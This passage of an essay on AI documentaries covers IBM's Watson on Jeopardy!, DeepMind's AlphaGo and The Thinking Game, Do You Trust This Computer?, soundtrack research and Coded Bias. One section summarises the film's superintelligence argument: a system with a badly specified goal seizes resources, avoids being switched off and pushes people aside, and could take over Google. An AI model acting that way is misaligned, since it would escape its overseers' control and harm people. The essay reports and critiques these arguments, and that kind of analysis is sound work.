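IBM didn't control the quiz itself. Sony, which owned Jeopardy!, fought with IBM for months over the details, according to a former contestant who had played practice games against Watson and wrote about it in McKinsey's *Changing the game*. Sony won at least one important argument, and Watson had to press a physical buzzer. IBM also repeatedly failed to get guarantees of promotion, according to an excerpt from Stephen Baker's book *Final Jeopardy* on the website Readers Entertainment.

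IBM had more power once the show came to its own building. Nearly 100 workers spent two weeks building a copy of the Jeopardy! set, with IBM's old slogan "Think" across the wall in several languages and the logo of its current advertising campaign on the floor. Ferrucci gave a talk that morning to clients including J.P. Morgan, American Express and the drug company Merck. Before the first clue, the programme showed an IBM video about the project. The advertising trade magazine Adweek described the first two episodes as "essentially half competition, half infomercial". Discover's *I'll Take Corporate Stiffs on Cheesy Sets for 200* congratulated IBM on getting three episodes of advertising, in which executives called Watson a game-changer for medicine and genomics.

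Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the other champion, but its win was less certain than those scores suggest. Watson had won only one of its three practice games against the same two men, and Ferrucci had put its chance of losing the match at between 25 and 28 percent. He thought the result was open until the last double-or-nothing clue of the final game. One match isn't enough to distinguish a machine that wins about three times in four from one that always wins, and headline writers and IBM salespeople had no reason to dwell on that.

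The broadcast had one way of showing viewers how unsure Watson was, an on-screen panel that listed its three best answers and its confidence in each. The host, Alex Trebek, thought the panel would distract people, so Ferrucci switched it off for an afternoon of practice, but Trebek asked for it back after one game. The panel wasn't available for the final clue of each game, when every contestant has to answer. On one of those clues, Watson was asked for an American city and answered Toronto. Its second choice was Chicago, the correct answer, and it had bet only $947, but the audience mostly saw a blunder.

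The quiz also made things easier for Watson in ways viewers would hardly notice. Language Log's *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day*, a post by linguists, pointed out that most clues specify quite precisely what kind of thing the answer is, and that the players never hold a conversation. A doctor has to talk with patients, and a patient describing a pain doesn't specify what kind of answer to look for.

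Next TV's *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' and ratings* gives an average national rating of 7.9 for the three evenings, meaning that 7.9% of American homes with a television, or roughly nine million households, watched on an average night. The Computer History Museum says that over 34 million Americans watched, which presumably counts individuals who saw any of the three episodes. NOVA averaged about five million viewers a week, which means that far more people saw Watson on the quiz show than in the documentary that explained it.

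### What became of Watson

IBM advertised Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory as the start of a technological revolution. Ten years later, in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021), Steve Lohr judged that Watson had neither transformed industries nor made the company rich. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent $62.1 million on a Watson system and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reported an audit that found the hospital had skirted purchasing rules.

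Another product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals. IBM's sales staff said that it could find new approaches to treating cancer. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, found that it created no new knowledge. Its advice came from recommendations entered by a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health division's data business, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The sale didn't include the core Watson technology. The name survived in more modest work. Slashdot's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021) quoted IBM's count of 40,000 Watson customers, many of whom used it to answer routine inquiries.

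When Ferrucci's team sorted Watson's test results by the year of the clue, accuracy fell by ten points for games after the mid-1980s, because the way clues were written had changed. The team could find and fix this because it had decades of clues with agreed answers. Cancer treatment changes too, but doctors disagree about the best choice, and the outcome may take years to appear. The televised match could not test how Watson would handle these problems, but IBM still used it to introduce Watson's move into medicine. "Fast-forward from that game show five years ago and we're in cancer now," the IBM executive John Kelly told the interviewer Charlie Rose.

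### AlphaGo

DeepMind's first film began as a request to record a Go match in Seoul. Its producer, Gary Krieg, explained in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday* that he was at Google Creative Lab, an in-house marketing team, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, asked it for a camera crew. Greg Kohs, a director who had worked for Creative Lab before, took the job. He and Krieg also filmed in London in the weeks before the match, and by their second day in Seoul they knew they had a feature film.

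*AlphaGo* (2017) follows the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program of that name beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Google owned DeepMind and supplied the film-makers, and DeepMind staged the match. DeepMind therefore had no outside producer to bargain with, as IBM had with Sony over Watson's *Jeopardy!* match, and the film had no separate funding like NOVA's.

Kohs brought a sports film-maker's instincts to the match. The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells Ben Cohen's account in The Wall Street Journal, says that he spent ten years at NFL Films, American football's film company, running around stadiums to film emotion away from the play. In Seoul he found much of that emotion on the losing side. Lee had expected to win easily. He apologised to the public after losing the third game, then won the fourth with a move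 that astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost all five games to an earlier version of the program before becoming an adviser to DeepMind.

The doubts in *AlphaGo* therefore come mainly from players, and they are moving because these men had devoted their lives to a game that a program now played better. Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat. But a champion's defeat can make viewers sad about progress without prompting them to ask who should direct it, or for whose benefit. Jennings came closer to that question when he told Aventine that he felt as if he had been "kicked outta the information economy" and probably wouldn't be the last.

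AlphaGo's promise held up much better than Watson's. DeepMind had presented Go as practice for scientific problems, and within five years its researchers had largely solved a famous one, predicting the shapes of proteins. They did it with AlphaFold, a separate system that took years to build and needed specialists in proteins, much as a medical Watson would have needed far more than a quiz machine. DeepMind chose a problem in which laboratories could measure the right answers, and that probably mattered as much as the victory in Seoul.

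AI4K12's *AlphaGo*, a catalogue for American schoolteachers, reproduces the film's publicity, according to which hundreds of millions of people watched the contest. That figure is for the live match, not the film. The film was released on Netflix, which published almost no viewing figures in those years, and on other paid services before becoming free on YouTube.

### The Thinking Game

After the AlphaGo match in Seoul, Kohs and Krieg kept filming inside DeepMind. Google funded *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright, according to The Express Tribune. By Kohs's account in Ain't It Cool News, he could go anywhere in the laboratory but couldn't tell one team what another was doing, because everything was confidential. The film premiered at the Tribeca festival in June 2024 and went on sale online in February 2025. Google released it for free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November 2025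 to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. Google also owns YouTube, so one corporate group was the film's subject, funder, copyright holder and distributor, and also measured its audience.

The film follows DeepMind's attempt to predict how a protein, a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists had worked on this for 50 years because a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Every two years, teams compete to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The film's most instructive stretch comes after DeepMind wins this competition for the first time, beating the runner-up by nearly 50 percent, as Marcus Chen recounts in *The Thinking Game* (2026). A biologist then explains that the predictions still aren't good enough to use, and Hassabis says they were "the best in the world at a problem the world's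 not good at".

Team members say on camera that they are disappointed and that several colleagues thought the project "a fool's errand". They rebuild the system and win the next competition, predicting so accurately that scientists declare the problem solved. Hassabis then asks how long it would take to predict the structure of every known protein, is told a month, and proposes doing it and giving the results away. DeepMind released about 200 million structures, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

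NOVA's programme aired before the match, so it couldn't follow Watson past its victory. Kohs kept filming after DeepMind's first win, so his film could show a corporate laboratory learning that its winning entry wasn't good enough and then improving it over the next two years. He told Ain't It Cool News that he had filmed "more head-scratching" than anything else. Test audiences couldn't follow early cuts, so the film-makers simplified them. The film still shows that winning a benchmark and being useful are different things, a lesson that would have helped viewers of the 2011 Watson broadcasts.

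The Express Tribune concedes that the portrait is flattering but says that critics who call it advertising "miss the point". The film could easily be both a portrait and an advertisement, since a company that owns the footage and has a real success to show doesn't need to falsify anything. Hassabis advised the film-makers to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it". Krieg liked this approach because it put people at the centre, but it also left the people who run DeepMind to explain why they were doing the work.

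Selection is a larger problem than flattery. Kohs says the crew filmed several of DeepMind's many research projects. In the first year he learned that solving protein folding might win a Nobel, and he pinned a card with a drawing of a medal to the film-makers' board under the code name ABBA. The film came to centre on protein folding, the project with the best possible ending. If the project had failed, Google would have owned several years of footage that it had little reason to show. NOVA, by contrast, broadcast its hour on Watson before the public knew who had won.

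Other parts of DeepMind's story don't fit a quest narrative. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and had DeepMind turn to building a commercial language model, which became Gemini. Hassabis accepted this, although he thought AI should be used to tackle disease and climate change. This conflict over the laboratory's purpose took place while Kohs was still filming, and an independent director with the same access would have wanted it at the centre of the film.

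Most of the doubts Chen describes are about whether the science will work. The exception, near the end, is a remark about AGI that governments would hold emergency meetings if an email announced that a superior alien civilisation was on its way. Chen credits this to Hassabis, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent critic of how companies build AI, has used the comparison for years. The film presents DeepMind as trying to build AGI, but the only response the warning mentions is from governments. Hassabis has given similar warnings elsewhere, including in interviews with CBS and in *The AI Doc* (2026).

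### What 300 million views means

*The Thinking Game* is by far the most-viewed AI documentary of the period. Chen recorded 301,913,693 views on 17 February 2026. The film had passed 200 million in four weeks, and Hassabis announced that milestone and called the film "perfect holiday viewing". Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) reported that the president's daughter had recommended the film to her followers.

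A YouTube view can represent much less viewing than a cinema ticket. When the film was collecting these numbers, YouTube counted a view after a minimum watch time that it never disclosed. People in the industry put it at about 30 seconds, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s new public viewcounts over-report actual engagement by 40%* (2026). If every view had stopped at 30 seconds, the total would come to about 2.5 million hours, and if every view had lasted the film's full 84 minutes, to more than 420 million. The public figure is consistent with anything in between, and one person can account for several views.

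In August 2026 YouTube loosened the rule and began counting a view as soon as the first frame loads. The advertising company Agentio then checked 75,000 videos and found that only six in ten views would have counted under the old rule. *The Thinking Game* got its 300 million views under the old rule, so newer films will look more popular in comparison than they are.

Advertising can also add to a video's view count. Tubefilter's *This Blank Video Makes A Point About YouTube View Counts* (2015) describes an advertising agency that paid $1,400 to show four minutes of blank white screen before other videos and got more than 100,000 views, at under 1.4 cents each. At the same price, 200 million views would cost less than $3 million, a small sum for Google, which sells the advertising space itself.

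Google's announcement doesn't mention any advertising for the film, and the public count doesn't separate paid views from others, so nobody outside the company can say how many there were. The low rate of likes may be a sign of paid views. Chen recorded 189,405 likes, or about 0.6 for every thousand views. Michaël Trazzi's independent documentary about a protest at DeepMind had 900 likes on 87,000 views, or about 10 per thousand, according to his *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*. People who come across a film as an advertisement rarely click "like", so heavy promotion would explain a gap that size. But people watching on a television may not bother either, and a small film by an activist attracts committed viewers. Paid promotion is a reasonable guess, and Google could settle it, because YouTube shows channel owners how many of their views came from advertising.

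## Do You Trust This Computer? and the danger documentaries of 2018 to 2020

While Greg Kohs was filming inside DeepMind, another American director, Chris Paine, was interviewing people who feared what laboratories like it might build. *Transcendent Man* had included two researchers who predicted catastrophe, but it was mainly an admiring portrait. Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) focuses on the dangers of AI and covers the benefits in a few minutes near the start.

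### The books and the famous warnings

Paine had better material than the BBC had in 2006. Viewers could only accept or reject Hugo de Garis's prophecy of a war over godlike machines. By 2018 writers had popularised an argument that needed neither a war nor a malicious machine. James Barrat, who made documentaries himself, presented it to general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), subtitled "Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era". Researchers later tested a CNN clip of Barrat on viewers. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2014).

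The argument that AI is dangerous starts from the idea that intelligence doesn't give a machine decent aims, so a very capable system could pursue a trivial or badly specified goal. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the machine has more resources and nobody switches it off. A system with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore push people aside without hating them.

Filmmakers can't film a goal, so they needed well-known people to make the argument. StationLM's *The Last Invention* recounts that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, described AI as "summoning the demon" and lobbied President Obama for regulation. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in November 2017 of "a new form of life that outperforms humans", according to Mike Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. Both men were famous for work outside AI, but their fame gave them a standing that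 de Garis never had. Hawking died three weeks before Paine's film premiered, and Paine dedicated it to him.

In Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' *Press Kit Do You Trust This Computer* (2018), Paine traces the idea for the film to about 2015, when he plugged his phone into his laptop, saw the question that became the title and realised his answer was no. By luck, the film opened in April 2018, just as the public was learning that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica might have harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users.

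### Paine's argument, in order

According to The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer Dialogue List* (2018), Paine opens with the creature's line from *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master." In the montage that follows, a voice announces that change is coming and nobody can stop it, an idea similar to the genie metaphor that anlen and Cizek are tired of. Then Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the robot series *Westworld*, complains that Hollywood has cried wolf so often that the public no longer listens. Paine illustrates this with clips from *2001* and *WarGames*, and returns to such films repeatedly.

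The film then turns to the benefits of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who has lost several relatives in car crashes, says automation could almost eliminate such crashes. A doctor praises software that reads mammograms, and Ray Kurzweil promises an end to ageing. About a tenth of the way in, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, asks how a smarter machine could fail to be better, and says he came to find that view a bit naive.

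Paine then presents the dangers roughly from the familiar to the strange. The film covers companies that collect personal data and use it to set prices, then uses Watson and a network that discovered cats on YouTube as examples of machines that learn by themselves. Barrat predicts that four million American drivers will be "unemployed soon", though most of them still had jobs in 2026. Rana el Kaliouby shows schoolchildren software that reads their faces, and Hiroshi Ishiguro, the roboticist from *Plug & Pray*, introduces his android Erica.

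The section on weapons has the best historical material. Peter Singer, who writes about war, recalls that Britain and the United States found submarine attacks on shipping horrifying during the First World War. Five hours after Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Russell says autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, are what keep him awake.

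The film then turns to superintelligence. Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer and does it in a way that conflicts with everything else people care about. Musk compares humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road, whose builders don't hate ants. This passage summarizes Bostrom's argument in about a minute and is the clearest in the film.

The film's emotional centre is an operation in which the surgeon Brian Herman tries to seal a swollen artery in a patient's brain. He isn't sure that the repair will hold, and stops because he puts the risk of disaster at about 20 percent. Afterwards he says he envies a computer, which would have felt nothing during the ten minutes he spent agonising. Then he wonders whether a machine could ever be compassionate. It is one of the few scenes in which someone both wants the machine and distrusts it.

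Late in the film Paine turns to Cambridge Analytica. He also covers the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging for a few minutes. Musk warns that a superintelligence could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". The film ends with him, and the reviewer for Nonfics sums up his closing message as a call to merge with AI. Kurzweil had offered the same remedy in *Transcendent Man*, but there the problem, in Entman's terms, was a frail body rather than an uncontrollable machine.

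### Who speaks and who doubts

The cast list in The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* has 26 names. In 78 minutes, each could have averaged three minutes if Paine had shown nothing else. These are the main ones:

| Profession | Interviewees | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Company founders and executives | Musk; el Kaliouby (Affectiva); Sean Gourley (Primer) | Superintelligence; reading emotions; jobs and weapons |
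| AI researchers | Russell; Andrew Ng; Horvitz; David Ferrucci; Ishiguro | Weapons and bad goals; neural networks; safer cars; Watson; androids |
| Other academics | Max Tegmark, physicist; Jerry Kaplan of Stanford | Loss of control; data, prices and jobs |
| Writers | Barrat; Nolan, screenwriter; John Markoff, journalist | The race to build AI; science fiction; Google and Facebook |
| Inventor and forecaster | Kurzweil | Longer life |
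| Doctors | Herman; Enrique Jacome | Surgery and trust |
| Defence specialists | Christine Fox, a former Pentagon official; Singer | Autonomous weapons |

Three of the 26 are women. Nobody on the list drives for a living or does data entry, the two jobs that Barrat predicts will disappear.

Paine cast no one as the sceptic. GeekWire's reviewer sensed that Horvitz, Ferrucci and Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, were less afraid of a machine takeover than the others. But Horvitz predicts machines "beyond human control" within about 65 years, and none of the three has a scene disputing Musk's views. Ng was the obvious candidate for the role, having compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015. In his main scenes, he explains how a network learned to spot cats and warns that radiology graduates may struggle to have a forty-year career.

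The strongest doubt comes from people who don't share it. Tegmark says it's tempting to dismiss the danger as decades away, and Russell replies with a story about Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 ruled out getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next day, was annoyed, and soon worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a new idea can quickly undercut an eminent expert's prediction. It's a weaker guide to timing, because a working chain reaction took until 1942 and Russell doesn't mention the confident denials that turned out to be right, points that a sceptic on screen could have raised.

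### Musk's free weekend

On the night of the premiere, the film-makers announced that Musk, one of the interviewees, would pay for anyone to stream the film free. "I think it's important that a lot people see this movie," he said in the statement, which BroadwayWorld printed. According to the announcement, the offer ended on Saturday at midnight, but Musk told his Twitter followers that it ran until Sunday night. He also posted the *Frankenstein* line. In *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, Ducharme (2018) found the line opaque, but it makes more sense as the film's opening words.

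He had 21 million followers, but neither the film's press material nor the coverage of the weekend gives the number of viewers. If between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of his followers had watched, the audience would have been between 21,000 and 210,000. *Do You Trust This Computer?* has fewer than 50 audience ratings on Rotten Tomatoes, which hints at a small audience, though people who streamed the film from its own website had little reason to rate it elsewhere.

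Paine's *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) had followed Musk's early years at Tesla, and Musk had praised its predecessor. The credits of the AI film name Paine and Tiffany Asakawa as executive producers, so there is no sign that Musk paid for the production. Still, he was a leading interviewee, the film's chief promoter and the sponsor of its release, and he had commercial interests in its subject. His proposed remedy is to join brains to computers, which is the business of his company Neuralink. He singles out DeepMind as dangerous, and he had co-founded its rival OpenAI. He may well have believed what he said, and he had been saying much the same for years, but viewers needed to know about Neuralink and OpenAI to judge it. In 2023 he started another company, xAI, to build advanced AI himself.

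### The reviews

Critics were mildly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes rates 69 percent of 13 reviews positive and quotes the New York Times calling the film "a sleek and engaging watch". Telescope Film's *Do You Trust this Computer?* collects others, including The Hollywood Reporter's, which found it more thoughtful than some of its predecessors. Film Threat's critic wrote approvingly that it "effectively plants the seeds of paranoia". Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018) is typical of the mixed reviews, calling the film "breezy to a fault" but a lively introduction for newcomers.

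The hostile reviews mostly complained that the film was too simple. The Verge's critic called it "more misleading than informative". FlickFilosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* makes the most useful version of this criticism, that Paine does not clearly separate a future machine that ignores human interests from companies that abuse data today. The reviewer also wanted the film to include opposing views, such as that of Google's Eric Schmidt, who thought Musk was wrong.

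That review illustrates its own complaint. The reviewer came away thinking that DeepMind's AI was the best poker player on the planet, but the program that beat poker professionals in 2017 came from Carnegie Mellon University. Paine cuts from DeepMind's Go victory to the blogger Tim Urban on poker, and then to Musk on DeepMind's access to Google's servers. Urban describes "it" as the best at both games, so a careful viewer could reasonably take "it" to be one machine. Musk adds that a small software update could let DeepMind's AI take over all of Google. DeepMind had been using its software to save energy in data centres, and the film moves on to superintelligence without explaining how a program for running cooling systems would get into anyone's email.

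Other shortcuts are easy to check. Gourley contrasts a $400 billion fighter-jet programme with a $500 AI that beats the best pilots, but the AI won in a simulator. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, says that the data people generate in one day, printed double-sided, would make a stack reaching the sun four times over. At his figure of 500 megabytes a person, with seven billion people and 4,000 characters to a sheet, the stack would reach a little over halfway. These shortcuts don't weaken the case for worrying about AI, but they do suggest that Paine's team preferred striking lines to correct ones.

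Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* objects instead that Paine never asked the founders to account for themselves. El Kaliouby charms a class of six-year-olds, but the film never mentions that Affectiva's software helps advertisers sell more Coca-Cola. Gourley talks about lost jobs but isn't asked about his own company, whose first customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm. Just before the credits, a message says that AI is a huge industry with "almost no regulations", and the reviewer wondered why Paine hadn't asked the industry leaders he interviewed how regulation might work. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* likewise found little in the film about Silicon Valley's lack of diversity or the interests of men like Musk.

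Even Movie Nation's friendly *Documentary Review* (2018) compares the film to a persuasive speech without its last step, the call to action. Paine answered this in McMahon's *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*. He said he had wanted to find out what smart people were afraid of, and that he trusted audiences to do their own work. That defence would work for a film with an open ending, but this one ends with Musk's proposal to merge with the machines.

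Paine did tell McMahon what remedies he wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons, regulation of data and of efforts to build AGI, and more women in the field. In the *Director's Statement* on the film's website, he called the threat from autonomous weapons the film's biggest concern. But as the Nonfics reviewer noticed, the call for an international ban comes in the middle of the film, where viewers can easily take it for just another event in the story, and one unlikely to achieve much. Moving those few minutes to the end would have given Paine his call to action without any new footage.

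### iHuman and We Need to Talk About A.I.

Two films on a similar subject soon followed. *iHuman* (2019), by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, was supported by the Norwegian Film Institute and promoted as a political thriller about power and social control. In it, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI warns that AI could make dictatorships permanently stable. His warning resembles Musk's about an immortal dictator, but the rulers are human, which gives viewers someone to oppose. Leanne Pooley's *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020) is closer to Paine's film. Paine used clips of *2001*, and Pooley cast its star, Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut who has to disconnect a murderous computer.

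### What the sound designers say

The Village Voice's critic also disliked the "bleep-bloop sounds" in Paine's film, and a blogger had complained about the eerie music in the BBC's *Human v2.0*. In *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives*, the University of York sociologists Chubb and Beer (2023) studied ten documentaries and interviewed five directors, composers and artists responsible for the sound in documentaries about AI.

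Chubb and Beer's sample leaves out Paine's film. It includes *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*, which deal with present harms, along with *iHuman*, *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, *AlphaGo*, *Almost Human*, *Robots: a brave new world*, *The Truth about Killer Robots*, *AI Final Countdown* and the BBC's two-part *Hyper Evolution*. Chubb and Beer found the films through web searches, took notes on recurring devices, and used the interviews to refine their themes. They kept the interviewees anonymous, so readers can't match a remark to a film.

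In music, counterpoint means combining two or more independent melodies. Chubb and Beer use the word as a metaphor for how a soundtrack relates people to machines, and they reduce the five kinds of counterpoint in Johann Fux's eighteenth-century textbook to four.

- **Matching voices.** Human and machine have equal weight but stay distinct. One designer gave a robot a flat, glitching voice to suit the picture, and another sequence has an electronic crescendo over an animated explosion.
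- **The dominant line.** One element drowns out the rest and tells viewers what to attend to. In *Hyper Evolution*, rising strings and a distorted cello accompany factory robots that the narration calls a bit menacing.
- **Being offset.** Contrasting sounds undercut each other. Erica, the android in Paine's film, appears in *Hyper Evolution* to gentle strings. When the narrators turn to Western fears of robots, a pounding synthesiser takes over.
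- **Pronounced mixing.** Human and machine sounds blend until the listener can't separate them. One designer used recordings of insects for the firing of brain cells. The composers of *The Social Dilemma* took one simple piece and made it colder and more electronic as the film went on.

The designers spoke openly about steering viewers' emotions. One said that music helps "funnel their emotions in the direction that the filmmaker wants to go", called this manipulative, and said it therefore had to be done responsibly. The same designer used recurring themes to tell viewers, almost without their noticing, which subject the film had returned to. Another described a long discussion about how dark a film should sound. That designer worried that it was getting too gloomy, and the team looked for a more ambiguous sound that would let viewers decide for themselves.

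These interviews are good evidence of what film-makers intend but poor evidence of how audiences respond, since people who compose soundtracks have every reason to think soundtracks matter. Chubb and Beer did not measure viewers' responses. They cite an experiment on background music in shark documentaries, and acknowledge that studies differ on how much such music changes what people think of a subject. The four types also overlap. For example, the cooling music in *The Social Dilemma* could count as a dominant line as easily as a mixture.

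Chubb and Beer tentatively suggest that independent film-makers use sound with more nuance, while big-budget producers such as Netflix use it to attract attention. Their categories make this hard to test. They list *Coded Bias* as a Netflix film, although Netflix acquired it after it was finished, and they class *AlphaGo* as independent, although its makers came from Google's marketing team.

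## Coded Bias and The Social Dilemma: documentaries about present harms

Chris Paine's film had covered both Facebook's data business and a future superintelligence. Two documentaries that premiered at Sundance in January 2020 dealt almost entirely with harm that AI already does. Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* is about software that assesses people's faces, job applications and risk of reoffending. *The Social Dilemma*, by Jeff Orlowski (not the Andrew Orlowski who reviewed *Human v2.0*), is about the programs that choose what people see on social media.

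Critics are the main characters in *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*. Earlier films about AI had mostly given them smaller roles, with the exception of Weizenbaum in *Plug & Pray*. In *Coded Bias*, Kantayya chose people who had studied the technology from outside or been harmed by it. Orlowski relied mainly on people who had built it, and he spent the following year responding to criticism of that choice.

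### The white mask

As a student at MIT's Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini took a class that asked students to read science fiction and build something inspired by it. She built a mirror to overlay another face, such as a lion's or Serena Williams's, on her reflection. The face-detection software didn't work well until she put on a white mask. In PBS's *Coded Bias*, she explains that programmers train such software on many examples of faces, and that many of the datasets she examined contained mostly men and mostly lighter-skinned people.

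She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then measured the problem in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), testing three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. The worst program misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, where random guessing would get about half wrong. No program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

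*Gender Shades* also found that lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6 percent of one standard test collection and 86.2 percent of another. Collections like these help explain how companies could miss such errors. If darker-skinned women make up one face in twenty, a program that gets 35 percent of them wrong loses less than two points on its overall score.

When Buolamwini sent the companies her results, IBM invited her in, reproduced the errors and improved its program by the day she presented the research. People had often told her that her skin was too dark for the cameras, but she says in the film that IBM's program improved because the company's priorities had changed, not the laws of physics.

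### What the error rates do and don't cover

Face software performs several tasks, and *Coded Bias* moves between them with little warning. Buolamwini's mirror failed at detection, which means finding a face in an image. Her study tested gender classification. The police vans that Kantayya films in London use identification, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people.

In the main confrontation of *Coded Bias*, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, then an undergraduate in Toronto, find similar biases in Amazon's software, and an Amazon vice-president replies that analysing faces and recognising them are completely different technologies. Buolamwini says on screen that this "doesn't even make sense". Amazon was partly right, since the error rate for guessing gender doesn't show how often a police system will pick the wrong person. But both kinds of program learn from collections of faces,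 so a bad result on one is a good reason to test the other. The American Civil Liberties Union had run such a test, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mug shots. Viewers hear Amazon's defence only from the two researchers Amazon was attacking.

Big Brother Watch, a British civil-liberties group, used freedom-of-information requests to show that 98 percent of the London police system's matches were wrong. That doesn't mean the software misjudged 98 percent of faces. If it scans 10,000 people, two of whom are on the watchlist, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, it will flag about 100 innocent people along with the two wanted ones. About 98 percent of its matches will then be wrong, although it judged 99 percent of the faces correctly. In the film, plainclothes officers search and fingerprint a 14-year-old in school uniform. Removing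 the racial bias probably wouldn't end such stops, because nearly everyone in a crowd is innocent.

Buolamwini doesn't think better accuracy is enough either. "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance," she says. The film therefore objects both that the software works badly on some people and that it works too well for its owners. IBM's improvement addressed the first problem and, if anything, worsened the second by making the software more useful for watching people.

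### The line-up

PBS's page for the television premiere of *Coded Bias* on 22 March 2021 lists the film's experts. Besides Buolamwini, they are the data journalist Meredith Broussard, the campaigner Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, the human rights lawyer Ravi Naik, and Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Umoja Noble and Zeynep Tufekci, who write about technology and power. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who left a hedge fund and wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, also has a large part. Seven of these eight are women, compared with three of the 26 people in Paine's cast, and none of the eight speaks for a technology company.

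*Coded Bias* also features people affected by automated systems. A partly secret scoring formula rated a Houston teacher as bad, though he had twice been Teacher of the Year. A program labelled a woman on probation in Philadelphia high-risk, though she had a job and two civic awards. Tenants in Brooklyn fought a landlord who wanted facial recognition at the door.

In Entman's terms, the problem is that unaccountable programs make unfair decisions, the cause is skewed data in the hands of powerful owners, and the remedy is law. O'Neil wants an equivalent of a drug regulator that would require companies to show that an algorithm is fair and legal before releasing it. When Stanford's AI institute, HAI, asked Kantayya what would correct the imbalance of power, her answer began with "Laws." The film builds towards Buolamwini's testimony to a congressional committee and then reports that several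 American cities have banned the technology. Viewers of *Coded Bias* therefore know what to ask for, unlike viewers of Paine's film.

Some of the film's claims are loose, and nobody on screen corrects them. One speaker says that an Amazon hiring tool rejected all résumés from women, then describes it rejecting those that mentioned a women's college or a women's sport, a much smaller group. Another recalls a 2010 experiment in which Facebook showed 61 million people an election-day message and sent 300,000 extra voters to the polls. The speaker adds that one such message could easily turn out three times as many people as swung the 2016 election, which was decided by about 100,000 votes. But the extra voters in 2010 were only half a percent of the people who saw the message. At that rate, adding 100,000 voters would take an audience of some 20 million, all on one side and all in the three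 states that settled the result, where only about 14 million people voted.

The World Socialist Web Site (2021) objected to the choice of experts. Its reviewer was annoyed that Broussard describes the founders of AI as a small and homogeneous group without discussing their discoveries. The film could have covered those discoveries, but Broussard's argument is that a few people who liked chess got to decide that winning at chess was a sign of intelligence, which doesn't depend on whether they were good scientists.

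### Against the science-fiction future

Kantayya loves science fiction, and she told Prism (2020) that it made her want to separate what is real from "sheer magical thinking about the future". Early in *Coded Bias* she runs clips of HAL, the Terminator and C-3PO while Broussard explains that most ideas about AI come from Hollywood. Broussard calls robots that think like people and take over the world "totally imaginary". She says the AI that exists is narrow AI, which is "just math" and does particular tasks.

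Coded Bias also covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to praise Hitler within hours. One speaker points out that this differs from films in which robots turn evil by themselves, because people taught Tay. Another sums up the argument by saying that the question is not what AI will do to us on its own but "What will the powerful do to us with the AI?"

The word "narrow" no longer fits the leading systems, and "just math" was never much reassurance, since any future AI will be maths too. But the question about the powerful doesn't depend on AI staying weak, because a police force or a landlord with a more capable system could do more of everything Kantayya filmed. The film obscures this by treating the distant danger as a fantasy.

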